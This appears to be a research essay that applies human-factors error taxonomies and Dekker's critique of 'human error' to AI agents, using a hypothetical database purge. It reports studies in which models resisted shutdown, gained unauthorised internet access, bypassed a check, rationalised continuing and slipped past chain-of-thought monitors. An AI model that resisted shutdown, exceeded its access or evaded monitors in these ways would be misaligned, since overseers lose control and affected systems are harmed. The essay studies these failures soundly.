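OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed failures to genuine confusion, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. An agent that still believes `default` is a test copy will honestly report that it followed its instructions. Confessions should therefore work better for violations than for mistakes the agent has not noticed.

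A model can confess that it broke a rule without revealing whether it did so knowingly. In OpenAI's example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its 11-word opening sentence as 12 words long. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement, which anyone could check by counting. The evidence about its intentions came from its earlier chain of thought, where it had written that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate.

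OpenAI found that confessions remained effective when the model had answered without a chain of thought. This is useful for monitoring, but it is also consistent with the model merely comparing its finished answer with the instructions, as an outside auditor would. That comparison would be enough to detect a broken rule, but not to establish what the model intended.

### How the assigned role changes the explanation

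An explanation can also depend on whether the model is presented as the one that made the error. Psychologists have described people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character or ability. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in language models.

They used 200 invented records of failures, half involving a person and an agent and half involving two agents. Each record was deliberately ambiguous. For example, a program might have timed out because the server was slow or because the agent had configured it badly. Each model read the same record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal fault and an external cause. These are some of the results for the 100 records involving a person:

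| Model | External as actor, internal as reviewer | Internal as actor, external as reviewer | Internal in both roles | External in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |

Random variation between answers would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. For GPT-5, 22 of the 23 changes were toward excusing the actor, so the role had an effect. In the two-agent records, the six models in the study changed their verdict in 26–39% of cases.

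GPT-5.1 rarely changed its verdict when a person was involved, but it was not necessarily accurate. It blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of 100 cases, although Li and colleagues had designed the records to leave the cause open. A readiness to accept blame could also make a confession like the one at PocketOS seem more informative than it is.

The models in this test had not caused the failures they were explaining, so the test measures the effect of addressing them as if they had, not the accuracy of their memory or introspection. In a second test, the researchers knew whether each case involved missing evidence or wrong reasoning. Three existing models classified 43–55% of cases correctly on financial questions and 34–56% on database queries. A small model that Li and colleagues trained for the task reached 71% and 61%.

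Other studies do not show a consistent self-serving bias. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that the credit and blame agents assigned themselves differed less than they did for people. But the agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, which leaves little room for a difference. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), GPT agents correctly traced a defect in 13.4% of cases when it came from their own company and 44.3% when it came from another. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far each agent was from the point where the defect entered, so it may not reflect self-protection.

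### When asking adds evidence

Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing people's reports about themselves with what they would say about someone else in the same situation. Only the parts of a report that an outsider could not have supplied suggest special access. A team could test agents the same way by planting known causes of error in 100 runs, then asking both the agent and a different model that reads the same transcripts to identify them. If the agent is right in 60 runs and the other model in 58, asking the agent adds almost nothing. The other model can't be a copy of the agent, because a copy would have the same internal access.

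By this standard, if the purging agent answers "I meant `staging`", the engineer learns very little. The original request mentioned staging, so any reader of the log could give that answer whether the error was a slip or a mistake. An answer such as "a comment in the configuration file describes `default` as the test copy" is more useful because the engineer can check it. If the comment exists and the agent read it before the deletion, the case for a mistake is stronger. The evidence is then the file and the log's record of when the agent read it, but the agent's answer helped the engineer find it.

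The wording of the question also matters. Ericsson and Simon warn that a person can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything about it. For the same reason, "Which database did you expect this command to change?" is a better question for the agent than "Did you think `default` was staging?" Asking about the target is also better than asking "Why did you do it?", which prompts the agent to theorize about causes. The engineer should ask about the target before mentioning the missing rows and while the full transcript is still in place.

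A mistaken explanation can do further harm if the agent saves it as a lesson for later runs. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models records of invented tasks in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools, but the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. With the lesson in memory, the models chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. In both conditions, the models could see the log showing which tool was more reliable. The rate fell to 3.1% when the instruction for writing lessons was the same after success and failure and allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change.

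## What besides the agent's words is evidence of intention?

Investigators who doubt an agent's own account can experiment on the agent. They can restart the model from a point saved before the error, change something it had read, and watch what it does, which they could not do with a nurse who picked up the wrong tablets. If they have access to the neural network, they can also examine its internal activity.

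Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much these methods can change a diagnosis. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that this internet was simulated. In September, after rerunning the models on edited records and examining their internal activity, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from their statements alone.

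### Changing the instructions

If an agent did something because it misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions should stop the behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind used this idea in 2025 to investigate why models sometimes resist shutdown, as Palisade Research had reported.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an agent works through maths problems until it receives a notice that asking for the next problem will shut down its machine. If it complies, it can't submit its answers. The researchers counted the agent as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so even pausing to save its work counted against it. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

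| Instructions and timing | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply if a shutdown notice arrives | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace the agent | 100% |
| No statement of precedence, but the notice arrives after the agent has submitted its answers | 100% |

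Google DeepMind concludes that the agent was trying to finish its task and could not tell which instruction took priority. If the agent had been trying to survive, it should also have resisted when it faced replacement or had already finished the task, but it did not resist in either case.

However, the clearer instructions also told the agent to keep asking for problems, because the researchers had noticed that it sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been a failed attempt to comply, which is a mistake in Reason's sense.

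*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), Palisade's follow-up, found that clearer instructions did not always end the resistance. It covered more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. When Google DeepMind tried both Palisade's wording and its own, Palisade's worked less well.

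The two groups disagree more about how reliably instructions stop the behaviour than about its motive, since Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the interference to the unfinished task. Their 97% figure matters for classifying errors because those models had been instructed not to interfere. The interference therefore looks more like a violation than a misunderstanding, although an order not to interfere doesn't establish whether it takes priority over the order to finish the task.

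An agent that obeys clearer instructions may not have misunderstood the earlier ones. A driver who stops parking in a bus lane after a warning may have known the rule all along. A reader of Google DeepMind's post similarly objected that the model may have worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it, and given more weight to explicit orders when it had them. One of the investigators replied that the results could be explained by a model that just follows instructions and notices that shutdown would stop this particular task. Under either explanation, the agent meant to avoid the shutdown, so the resistance was not a slip. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent misjudged its orders or knowingly set one aside.

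A better test of whether a false belief caused the error is to change what the agent believes and leave the rule alone. Suppose a team adds a note to the purging agent's configuration file that `default` connects to production, then restarts the agent. If the agent now switches to `staging`, its original error was probably a mistake about the connection. If it still deletes through `default`, a false belief was probably not the cause, and a violation or a slip is more likely.

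Anthropic ran tests of this kind on Claude Mythos 5. When it strengthened the evidence at one decision point that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model's actions therefore depended much less on the belief it had written down than a reader of the log would think. An explicit statement that the system was live stopped it from taking that route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

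Claude Opus 4.7 had already acknowledged that its target was a real company, and further evidence of this barely changed how often it went ahead (69% of runs without the evidence and 67% with it). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firmer note in the user's message cut it to zero. The error seems to have depended on a false belief that it had permission, which makes it resemble a mistake. But such a notice forbids access as well as correcting the belief, so it could also have stopped an agent that knew the rule and was ignoring it.

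Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, warn that it is often hard to know what a change to a prompt really alters. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email, and it found that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. It raised concerns in 65% of runs, and in 35% after the researchers removed the ethically troubling content. Changing the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it did have an effect after they removed several other concerns. If one change makes no difference to an agent's behaviour, the agent may still have other sufficient reasons for that behaviour.

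*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models' motives, describes a case that combines several such tests. Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small addition to a software library, but an automatic check blocked it because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by bypassing the check without fixing the errors. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, which is consistent with avoiding work. When they described the situation in the third person and asked what to do, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. These results are evidence against both a slip and a misreading of the task. It remained unclear whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. It did not try to hide its shortcut when it had the chance, but it may have suspected a test or failed to see the opportunity.

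### Rerunning the same moment

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore act differently each time it is run from the same saved point. Resampling means running the model repeatedly from that point to see how often it takes the same action.

To find out where an error enters, a team can resample in two places. It can keep everything up to and including the stated plan and rerun only the command, and it can go back to just before the plan and rerun that. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Four agents have each deleted rows through `default`, and the team reruns each agent 100 times from both points:

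| Agent | Plans that name `default` | Commands that use `default` after a plan that names `staging` | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| B | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 20% |
| C | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| D | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 95% |

If every agent uses `default` whenever its plan names it, the overall rate is:

P(error) = P(plan names `default`) + P(plan names `staging`) × P(command uses `default`, given a `staging` plan)

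Agent A always plans correctly but goes wrong in carrying out 20% of its plans, so its errors look like slips. Agent B plans incorrectly 20% of the time but never goes wrong in carrying out a correct plan, so its errors look like mistakes. Both have an error rate of 0.20, calculated as 0 + 1 × 0.20 for A and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0 for B. The error rate therefore separates agents that err occasionally from agents that err almost every time, but it doesn't separate A from B.

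Agent C is harder to classify. Its commands contradict its plan 95% of the time, so the plan may not be guiding them, and if it isn't, departing from it is not a slip. The team can test this by replacing the plan, much as Mouseli and Moayedi swapped their agents' reasoning about locked files. If `default` appears equally often whichever connection the plan names, the plan has no influence on the command. The team can also delete the twenty earlier queries on `default` from the record. If the commands then follow the plan, habit was overriding a plan that would otherwise have guided them, which is Norman's capture error.

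Sometimes the program draws an unlikely token. If the model gives `staging` a probability of 98% and `default` 2% each time, the chance of drawing `default` at least once in 50 deletions is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If this happens in the command, the action departs from the plan and fits the definition of a slip, although it resembles a keyboard fault more than a habit. If it happens in the line that states the target, the agent will probably then use `default` in the command, and the error will look like a mistake.

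Making the program always choose the most probable token would prevent both errors. It would also prevent agent A's errors, which differ only in degree, but the team still needs to find out what raised A's probability of `default` to 20%.

Anthropic resampled both the beliefs and the actions of an unreleased research model. The model had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. When the researchers reran that stretch, it wrongly concluded in 75% of reruns that the internet was simulated. Much later in the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, so someone reading only the original log would have overestimated its restraint. It always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never did when the statement described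 a simulation.

So the research model acted on its belief, as an agent does when it makes a mistake. But its wish to continue the task seems to have influenced how it read the evidence. A separate copy of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, read 66% of them as signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. Reason's questions don't cover how an actor came by a false belief, so anyone using them would classify this case the same way as an innocent misreading.

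Another result resembles a lapse. When a reminder of the task's limits was the latest message, Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. The earlier reminder was still in the model's context, but a few steps of the model's own activity had weakened its effect.

Reruns have limits as evidence. They often start after the agent has done something harmful, and the model may merely continue the pattern. Anthropic also used another model to simulate the responses of outside systems, which may have differed from the real ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that an ordinary team can't rerun the agent unless it has saved the message history and the state of the files.

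### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct one. Variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails the same way every time and approaches 1 if its failures are inconsistent.

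The simplest case is a single test that a model fails in a proportion *p* of its runs. The error is then *p*, the squared bias is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Agents A and B in the invented example would both score 0.80, and C and D would both score 0.05. In this case, the measure depends only on the error rate, so it can't separate planning from execution either.

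Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and safety questions, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. When the models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which partly explains this, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though these were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

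Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. Agents can rarely do this, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

The researchers expect failures of more capable models on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction concerns the overall pattern of failures, so it is little help in classifying any single one. An agent that always believes `default` is a test copy will fail very consistently without pursuing a wrong goal, while an agent that violates a rule in one run out of five may do so knowingly each time. A consistent error gives a team good reason to look for a stable cause, but that cause could be a false belief, a habit or a preference.

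### What the network's activity shows

A probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used to guess a model's final answer might also show whether the network was representing `staging` while it wrote `default`. If the probe can tell the two targets apart in cases it was not trained on, the network's activity contains information that distinguishes them.

Even if a network's activity carries information about a connection, the network may not be using that information to choose the command. The purging agent has read a configuration file that names both connections, so its activity may carry information about both, whichever one it intends to use. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one circuit drives an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. A `staging` signal during the `default` command could therefore fit either a slip or a violation by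 an agent that had turned to production because the `staging` password kept failing. To show that the signal affects the command, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the command changes. Lindsey used this method when he inserted the pattern for "bread" and the model's answers shifted.

Training a probe to detect intention is hard because researchers need examples in which they already know what the agent intended. If they label the examples by the target the agent wrote down, the probe may learn only to recognise what the agent wrote.

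Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Claude Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, its descriptions contained signs that the model was representing the environment as real. The tool's explanations can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model's statements misrepresented its internal state. The tool also repeatedly described the model as rationalising in 4% of the answers where the model had called its actions harmless. But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have summarised that argument.

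Researchers disagree about which evidence should count most. Anthropic puts the most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though models' reasoning had misled it in July. Singh and colleagues use the reasoning mainly to generate hypotheses, and found that changing the prompt was by far the most effective way to test them. A related paper, *Model Incrimination*, seeks agreement among independent experiments, since nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action.

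Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also consider what alternatives the agent had. When the researchers gave Anthropic's research model a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every rerun that started from the point where its original target had disappeared. This is evidence against the model having a fixed aim of attacking other systems.

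### Where two studies draw the line

Researchers who examine hundreds of cases can't run these experiments on each one, so they need an easier way to tell deliberate behaviour from malfunction.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They made small changes to harmless instructions until an agent did something unsafe. On operating-system tasks, this worked with Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of the changes they started with. They counted a harm only if the agent worked towards it in a coordinated way, and used the agent's chain of thought as an "imperfect proxy" for whether it had.

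Jones and colleagues' terms don't match Reason's. Their example of a "general mistake", which they exclude, is an agent that understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. Reason would call that a slip. Their main example of goal-directed harm is an agent that weakens the login security of a whole computer because it misreads an ambiguous request about one account. The agent carries out its plan under a false belief, so Reason would call that a mistake. A chain of thought is reasonably good evidence for telling slips from mistakes, because it often shows what the agent was about to do. But Jones and colleagues' criterion doesn't separate mistakes from violations, because an innocent misreading and a knowing violation can both produce coordinated steps towards harm.

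For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched public posts on X for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. Of about 3.4 million posts, 183,420 passed a first screening, and a language model scored each of these from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and meant that ordinary explanations were less plausible than one related to scheming. They instructed the model to "default to mundane error" if in doubt. They counted 698 separate incidents with a score of at least 5 between October 2025 and March 2026.

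This default makes sense when counting incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts show real scheming, and a scorer catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would report 585 incidents, 495 of them false. Past investigations are another reason for caution. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations, and UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that such behaviour is often compatible with innocent explanations.

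The total depends heavily on the threshold, though. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. The scoring model agreed well with two experts on a sample of 52 posts, with a kappa of 0.77. But because they all read the same posts, their agreement shows only that they applied the scale consistently, not that they identified the agents' intentions correctly.

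Assuming mundane error by default is much less suitable for investigating a single incident. "Mundane error" covers slips, lapses and mistakes, which need different fixes, and calling an unresolved case an error gives a diagnosis when the evidence for one is missing. The two possible misclassifications also differ in how much harm they can do. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, a simple filter on destructive commands may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent deliberately subverting its controls will find a way round it.

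An agent that gives itself plausible excuses also benefits most from the default. New monitors that Anthropic tested on the chain of thought missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A team that can't tell whether the purging agent made a mistake or committed a violation should record the case as undetermined and choose a fix that would work for both.

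## Do the objections to the label "human error" apply to agents?

Since the 1980s, some human-factors researchers have argued that calling an action an error explains little about it and often ends an investigation too early. Slips, lapses and mistakes are all kinds of error, so the argument bears on them too, and a team that can tell them apart may still be asking the wrong question.

### A judgement and a symptom

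In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) point out that people rarely call an action an error unless something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. By then they know the outcome, which affects how they judge the action. In one of the book's hospital cases, a practitioner scheduling a busy weekend of operations broke policy by committing all her resources, which left none for a trauma patient. If a trauma patient had arrived, colleagues would probably have called her decision an error. But if she had delayed an operation to keep staff free and the delay had harmed the waiting patient, they could have called that an error too.

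Woods and colleagues also regard an error as a symptom rather than a cause. In their oldest example, from 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later compared observers and found wide differences among them. The methods of the day required people to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw through a telescope. Dismissing more assistants would not have solved the problem, and astronomers solved it by changing their instruments and methods.

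The book explains errors using a principle called local rationality. Under this principle, people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, focus of attention, goals and available time. An investigator who finds an action baffling has therefore not yet understood the situation as the actor saw it.

At one nuclear power plant, for example, managers required workers to follow written procedures word for word, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, and also if they followed it and got a bad result. One worker described how they coped as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". An investigator could correctly label many of their shortcuts as violations, but the label would not identify the dilemma, which new workers would also face.

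### Counting errors in air traffic control

In *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001), Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti object to the unclear meaning of "human error", its use as a cause, the arbitrary points at which investigators stop, and the way the term works in practice. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker makes similar arguments about meaning and causes in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*. "Error" can refer to the cause of a failure, the failure itself or a departure from some standard, so two people who count errors may be counting different things. The causes of an accident also branch out, and the evidence doesn't determine where an investigator should stop tracing them, so the cause named in a report depends partly on where someone stopped.

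Hollnagel and Amalberti report a trial of a method for recording errors in air traffic control. According to Dekker's *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers used the method while watching other controllers work. All the observers had received the same instruction, but the psychologists and the controllers among them recorded different numbers and kinds of errors. Very few errors appeared in both groups' notes.

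The controllers doing the work could tell both groups of observers that they had misread it. Some of the supposed errors were deliberate strategies for handling problems that the controllers foresaw and the observers did not. Observers with experience of air traffic control also explained the errors in terms of equipment, staffing and time, while the psychologists preferred explanations based on lapses of attention or limits of memory.

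A single trial of one recording method gives no usable estimate of how often observers disagree in general. The small overlap between the two groups' notes also doesn't distinguish events that one observer missed from events that both saw but judged differently. The controllers' corrections are a more serious problem for error classification, because they concern events that an observer did see and took for errors. The observers needed to know what the controllers were planning to judge those events correctly.

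### Reason's own view of accidents

Reason disagreed that the idea of error should be abandoned. In a 2003 book that Dekker quotes, Reason and Alan Hobbs call the denial that errors exist a "doubtful line of argument". But Reason also thought that an investigation should look beyond the person who erred. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an accident results from weaknesses at several levels, some of which may have gone unnoticed for years. Woods and colleagues use this part of his work in their own critique.

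*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) turned the model into a practical scheme, HFACS, developed from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. Investigators classify the unsafe act, then the conditions that preceded it, the supervision and the influence of the organisation. Shappell and Wiegmann compare attributing an accident to aircrew error alone to telling patients they are "sick" without examining them further.

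The lowest level of HFACS is close to Reason's classification. "Skill-based errors" include failures of attention and memory, such as when a crew is so absorbed in a burnt-out warning light that it doesn't notice the aircraft descending. "Decision errors" correspond to Reason's mistakes. Perceptual errors have their own category, so the train driver who sees a red signal as green would be easier to classify than with Reason's questions. Violations form a separate branch.

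Dekker thinks such schemes repeat the fault they are supposed to correct. An investigator who uses HFACS to examine the supervisors' role chooses from categories such as failure to provide guidance, oversight or training. These are also judgements about what somebody should have done, and they don't explain why the supervisors acted as they did. In Dekker's view, HFACS "simply re-locates" the error, and the blame, to the supervisors.

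He also objects that the scheme barely covers the design of tools, which it lists only as "poor design" at the organisational level. In 1947, Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones found that pilots confused the handles for the flaps and the landing gear because they looked and felt alike and were next to each other. Engineers could tell from that finding what to change, but they could not tell from "inadvertent use of flight controls", an HFACS entry under skill-based errors.

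Dekker's best example is the crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators in the hold caught fire. Mechanics had sent the generators off without safety caps. The work card told them to cap any generator that had not been "expended", but the ones they were removing were "expired", meaning only that they were past their approved life. The Miami hangar also had no caps. A coder could record the omission as a procedural error by the mechanics and inadequate guidance by their supervisors. Both entries could be right, but a reader of the database would not learn about the work card's wording or the missing caps.

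This is a strong objection to treating a completed form as an explanation. It is a weaker objection to using HFACS as a list of places to look, since an investigator who has to consider supervision and the organisation is more likely to hear about the caps than one who stops at the mechanics.

### How far coders agree

If trained people apply error labels consistently, the labels are not wholly arbitrary. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has the most evidence on this point, though researchers dispute what that evidence shows. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, with higher agreement after more training. Wiegmann and Shappell also created HFACS.

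Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that only six of the studies had specifically tested agreement between coders, and five of those found the scheme unreliable. Three of the five had reported acceptable agreement overall, but attributed it largely to coders agreeing on which codes plainly did not apply.

Suppose two coders each pick three of 149 codes for the same accident, with none in common. They disagree about every code that either of them thought relevant, but their raw agreement is 143 / 149, or 96%, because it counts the 143 codes that neither picked. Their kappa score would be slightly below zero, which is no better than chance.

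Scott Shappell replied that the US Department of Defense had added 147 detailed subcategories to the original scheme to create the unreliable version. He also said that some studies made coders identify the causal factors in a report before classifying them, so they could disagree at both steps.

Analysts agree more when someone else has already picked out the events. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) gave 125 safety professionals two days of training and then asked them to classify 95 causal factors from real accidents. Agreement between the participants was acceptable overall, and agreement between each person's own classifications two weeks apart was slightly higher. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, three trained analysts coding observations from heart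 surgery reached kappa values of 0.635 and 0.642 in the two parts of the study.

However, in the experiment with 125 coders, agreement fell below the minimum standard for five of the 19 categories, including skill-based errors and decision errors, the closest counterparts to slips and mistakes. Coders can evidently agree on much about an accident and still disagree on the distinction that depends most on what the person intended. Agreement also doesn't make a label correct, because coders who read the same report can all be misled by what it leaves out.

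### Blame when the operator is a program

Many of the objections to the label "human error" concern fairness to the people closest to the accident. When prosecutors charged employees of ValuJet's maintenance contractor, an aviation magazine approved, arguing that workers should have some fear of prosecution. Dekker argues that such fear makes people keep problems to themselves, so an organisation cannot punish and learn at the same time.

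This objection is weaker for agents. An agent has no licence or job to lose, so a team can say that the purging agent made a mistake without harming anyone's career. The agent's log also records near misses, even if someone would prefer to hide them.

But punishment has a counterpart in training. Experiments on the chain of thought suggest that penalising a model for reasoning that reveals bad behaviour can remove that reasoning and leave the behaviour. This is close to Dekker's fear that prosecution will deprive an organisation of the information it needs.

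Blame can also move to people near the agent. The engineer who asked for the purge may have looked at the command for only two seconds before approving it, after an afternoon of approving harmless ones. Calling this a failure of oversight moves the error from the agent to the engineer, in the way Dekker describes. Conversely, saying "the agent made an error" can protect a company from blame for giving the agent production credentials for a job in staging.

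### What the agent had to work with

Woods and colleagues apply local rationality to machines as well as people. They hold that every problem-solver has limited knowledge and limited capacity to process it, and they suggest using the same questions about knowledge, attention and goals for teams that include expert systems. They also describe computer programs that work through an emergency with restricted resources, so that researchers can see what makes the emergency difficult.

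One such emergency is a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Normally, radiation on the side of the plant that should have none reveals the fault early. If the radiation monitors aren't working, the remaining signs fit several faults, and the diagnosis takes much longer. Experienced crews had this trouble in real and simulated accidents, and researchers found the same result with the program. The missing signal made the diagnosis hard for any problem-solver with similar limits.

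Asking the same questions about the purge case reveals possible causes that the word "mistake" leaves out. The agent may have had no file that gave the destination of `default`. The relevant line may have been in its context, but thousands of words back, before a long series of test results. Or the agent may have been told to finish the job by morning and forbidden to use the only connection that worked. Each of these conditions would also affect the next agent, even if it were a different model.

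Error counts leave out this context. Dekker illustrates the problem with a deliberately ridiculous calculation. Medical errors kill up to 98,000 people a year in the United States, or 0.14 for each of its 700,000 doctors. Gun accidents kill about 1,500, or 0.000019 for each of 80 million gun owners. By this measure, doctors are about 7,500 times as dangerous as gun owners, but the comparison ignores the fact that doctors treat people who are already ill. Similarly, an agent that runs database migrations may make a greater number of serious errors than one that tidies documentation, even if it is more careful.

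Local rationality is a poor guide to slips, though. Woods and colleagues say they focus mainly on how people form intentions, and they largely leave slips to others. Someone who means to switch on the toaster but switches on the kettle has no reason for choosing the kettle. Similarly, an agent can write `default` because the program that runs it happened to draw an unlikely token. An investigator who insists that the command made sense to the agent will have to invent a belief to explain it, and will then record a slip as a mistake.

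### Where to stop, and who designed the operator

The problem of where to stop tracing causes is at least as bad for agents as for people. The rows disappeared because the agent wrote `default`. It wrote `default` because that was the connection it had been using, or because nobody had documented where the connection led. The causes can be traced further back to the person who chose the name, the company that supplied the credentials, the maker of a tool that deletes without confirmation, and the training that produced the model's habits.

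Woods and colleagues explain that people choose different causes from such a list depending on which situation they consider normal, and on whether they want to assign liability, restore confidence or make the system safer. If a dropped cigarette starts a fire, nobody blames the oxygen in the room, but the oxygen is the cause if the fire breaks out in a laboratory that was supposed to exclude it. After an agent deletes a customer's data, the hosting company has an interest in naming the agent as the cause, while the agent's developer would rather name the hosting company's interface.

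Reruns help by making the comparison explicit. Suppose an agent deletes from production in 40 of 100 reruns. The number falls to 2 when the team renames the connection to `live-customers`, and to 37 when it instead adds an instruction to be careful. This would show that the name mattered much more than the missing advice, but not that it was *the* cause, because removing the production credentials would have prevented every deletion. Reruns also test only the changes that somebody thought of and could make, which for most companies excludes changes to the model's training.

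Design is harder to neglect when the operator is also designed. Engineers who read Fitts and Jones could change the control handles but had to take pilots more or less as they were. The people who build an agent choose its model, its standing instructions, its tools and how much of its earlier work it can still read. "Agent error" therefore does not contrast with a design fault in the way that "pilot error" contrasted with a fault in the aircraft.

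In the incident with Prisma's shadow database, for instance, the loss depended both on the address the agent entered and on a tool that wipes whatever database it finds there. Woods and colleagues would apply local rationality to the tool's designers as well. Wiping without confirmation is reasonable for a disposable database, and a designer who pictured a careful human user may not have expected an agent to enter the address. The label "designer error" would explain the loss no better than "agent error" does.

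### Who can correct the observer?

The observers in the air traffic control study had to catch events as they happened. Someone who investigates an agent has the full trajectory and can reread it, so readers should disagree less often because one missed what another saw. Investigators also have less doubt that something went wrong after a damaging incident. The study is more relevant to teams that search ordinary runs for errors, where a reader may take sensible work for an error.

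Departures from procedure are especially easy to misread as errors. In a flight simulator study that Woods and colleagues describe, researchers gave crews a broken fuel gauge and expected them to follow the standard procedure for feeding fuel to the engines, which in this situation would lead to the loss of an engine. One flight engineer chose a non-standard arrangement as a precaution and avoided all the problems the researchers had planned, but an observer with a checklist would have recorded that choice as an error.

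An agent might likewise open a connection to production before a purge in staging. A reader could flag this as careless, although the agent may have been checking which server each name pointed to. Observers could ask the controllers about their actions and be corrected, but an agent's explanation is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a step whether or not it had one at the time.

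Another method from *Behind Human Error* applies better to agents. In its "neutral observer" test, similar practitioners say what they would have thought or done at the same point, without being told the outcome. After an airliner crashed near Strasbourg, people in the industry recalled earlier flights on which pilots had confused the modes of the cockpit automation in a similar way, which was evidence of a weakness in the design rather than in one crew.

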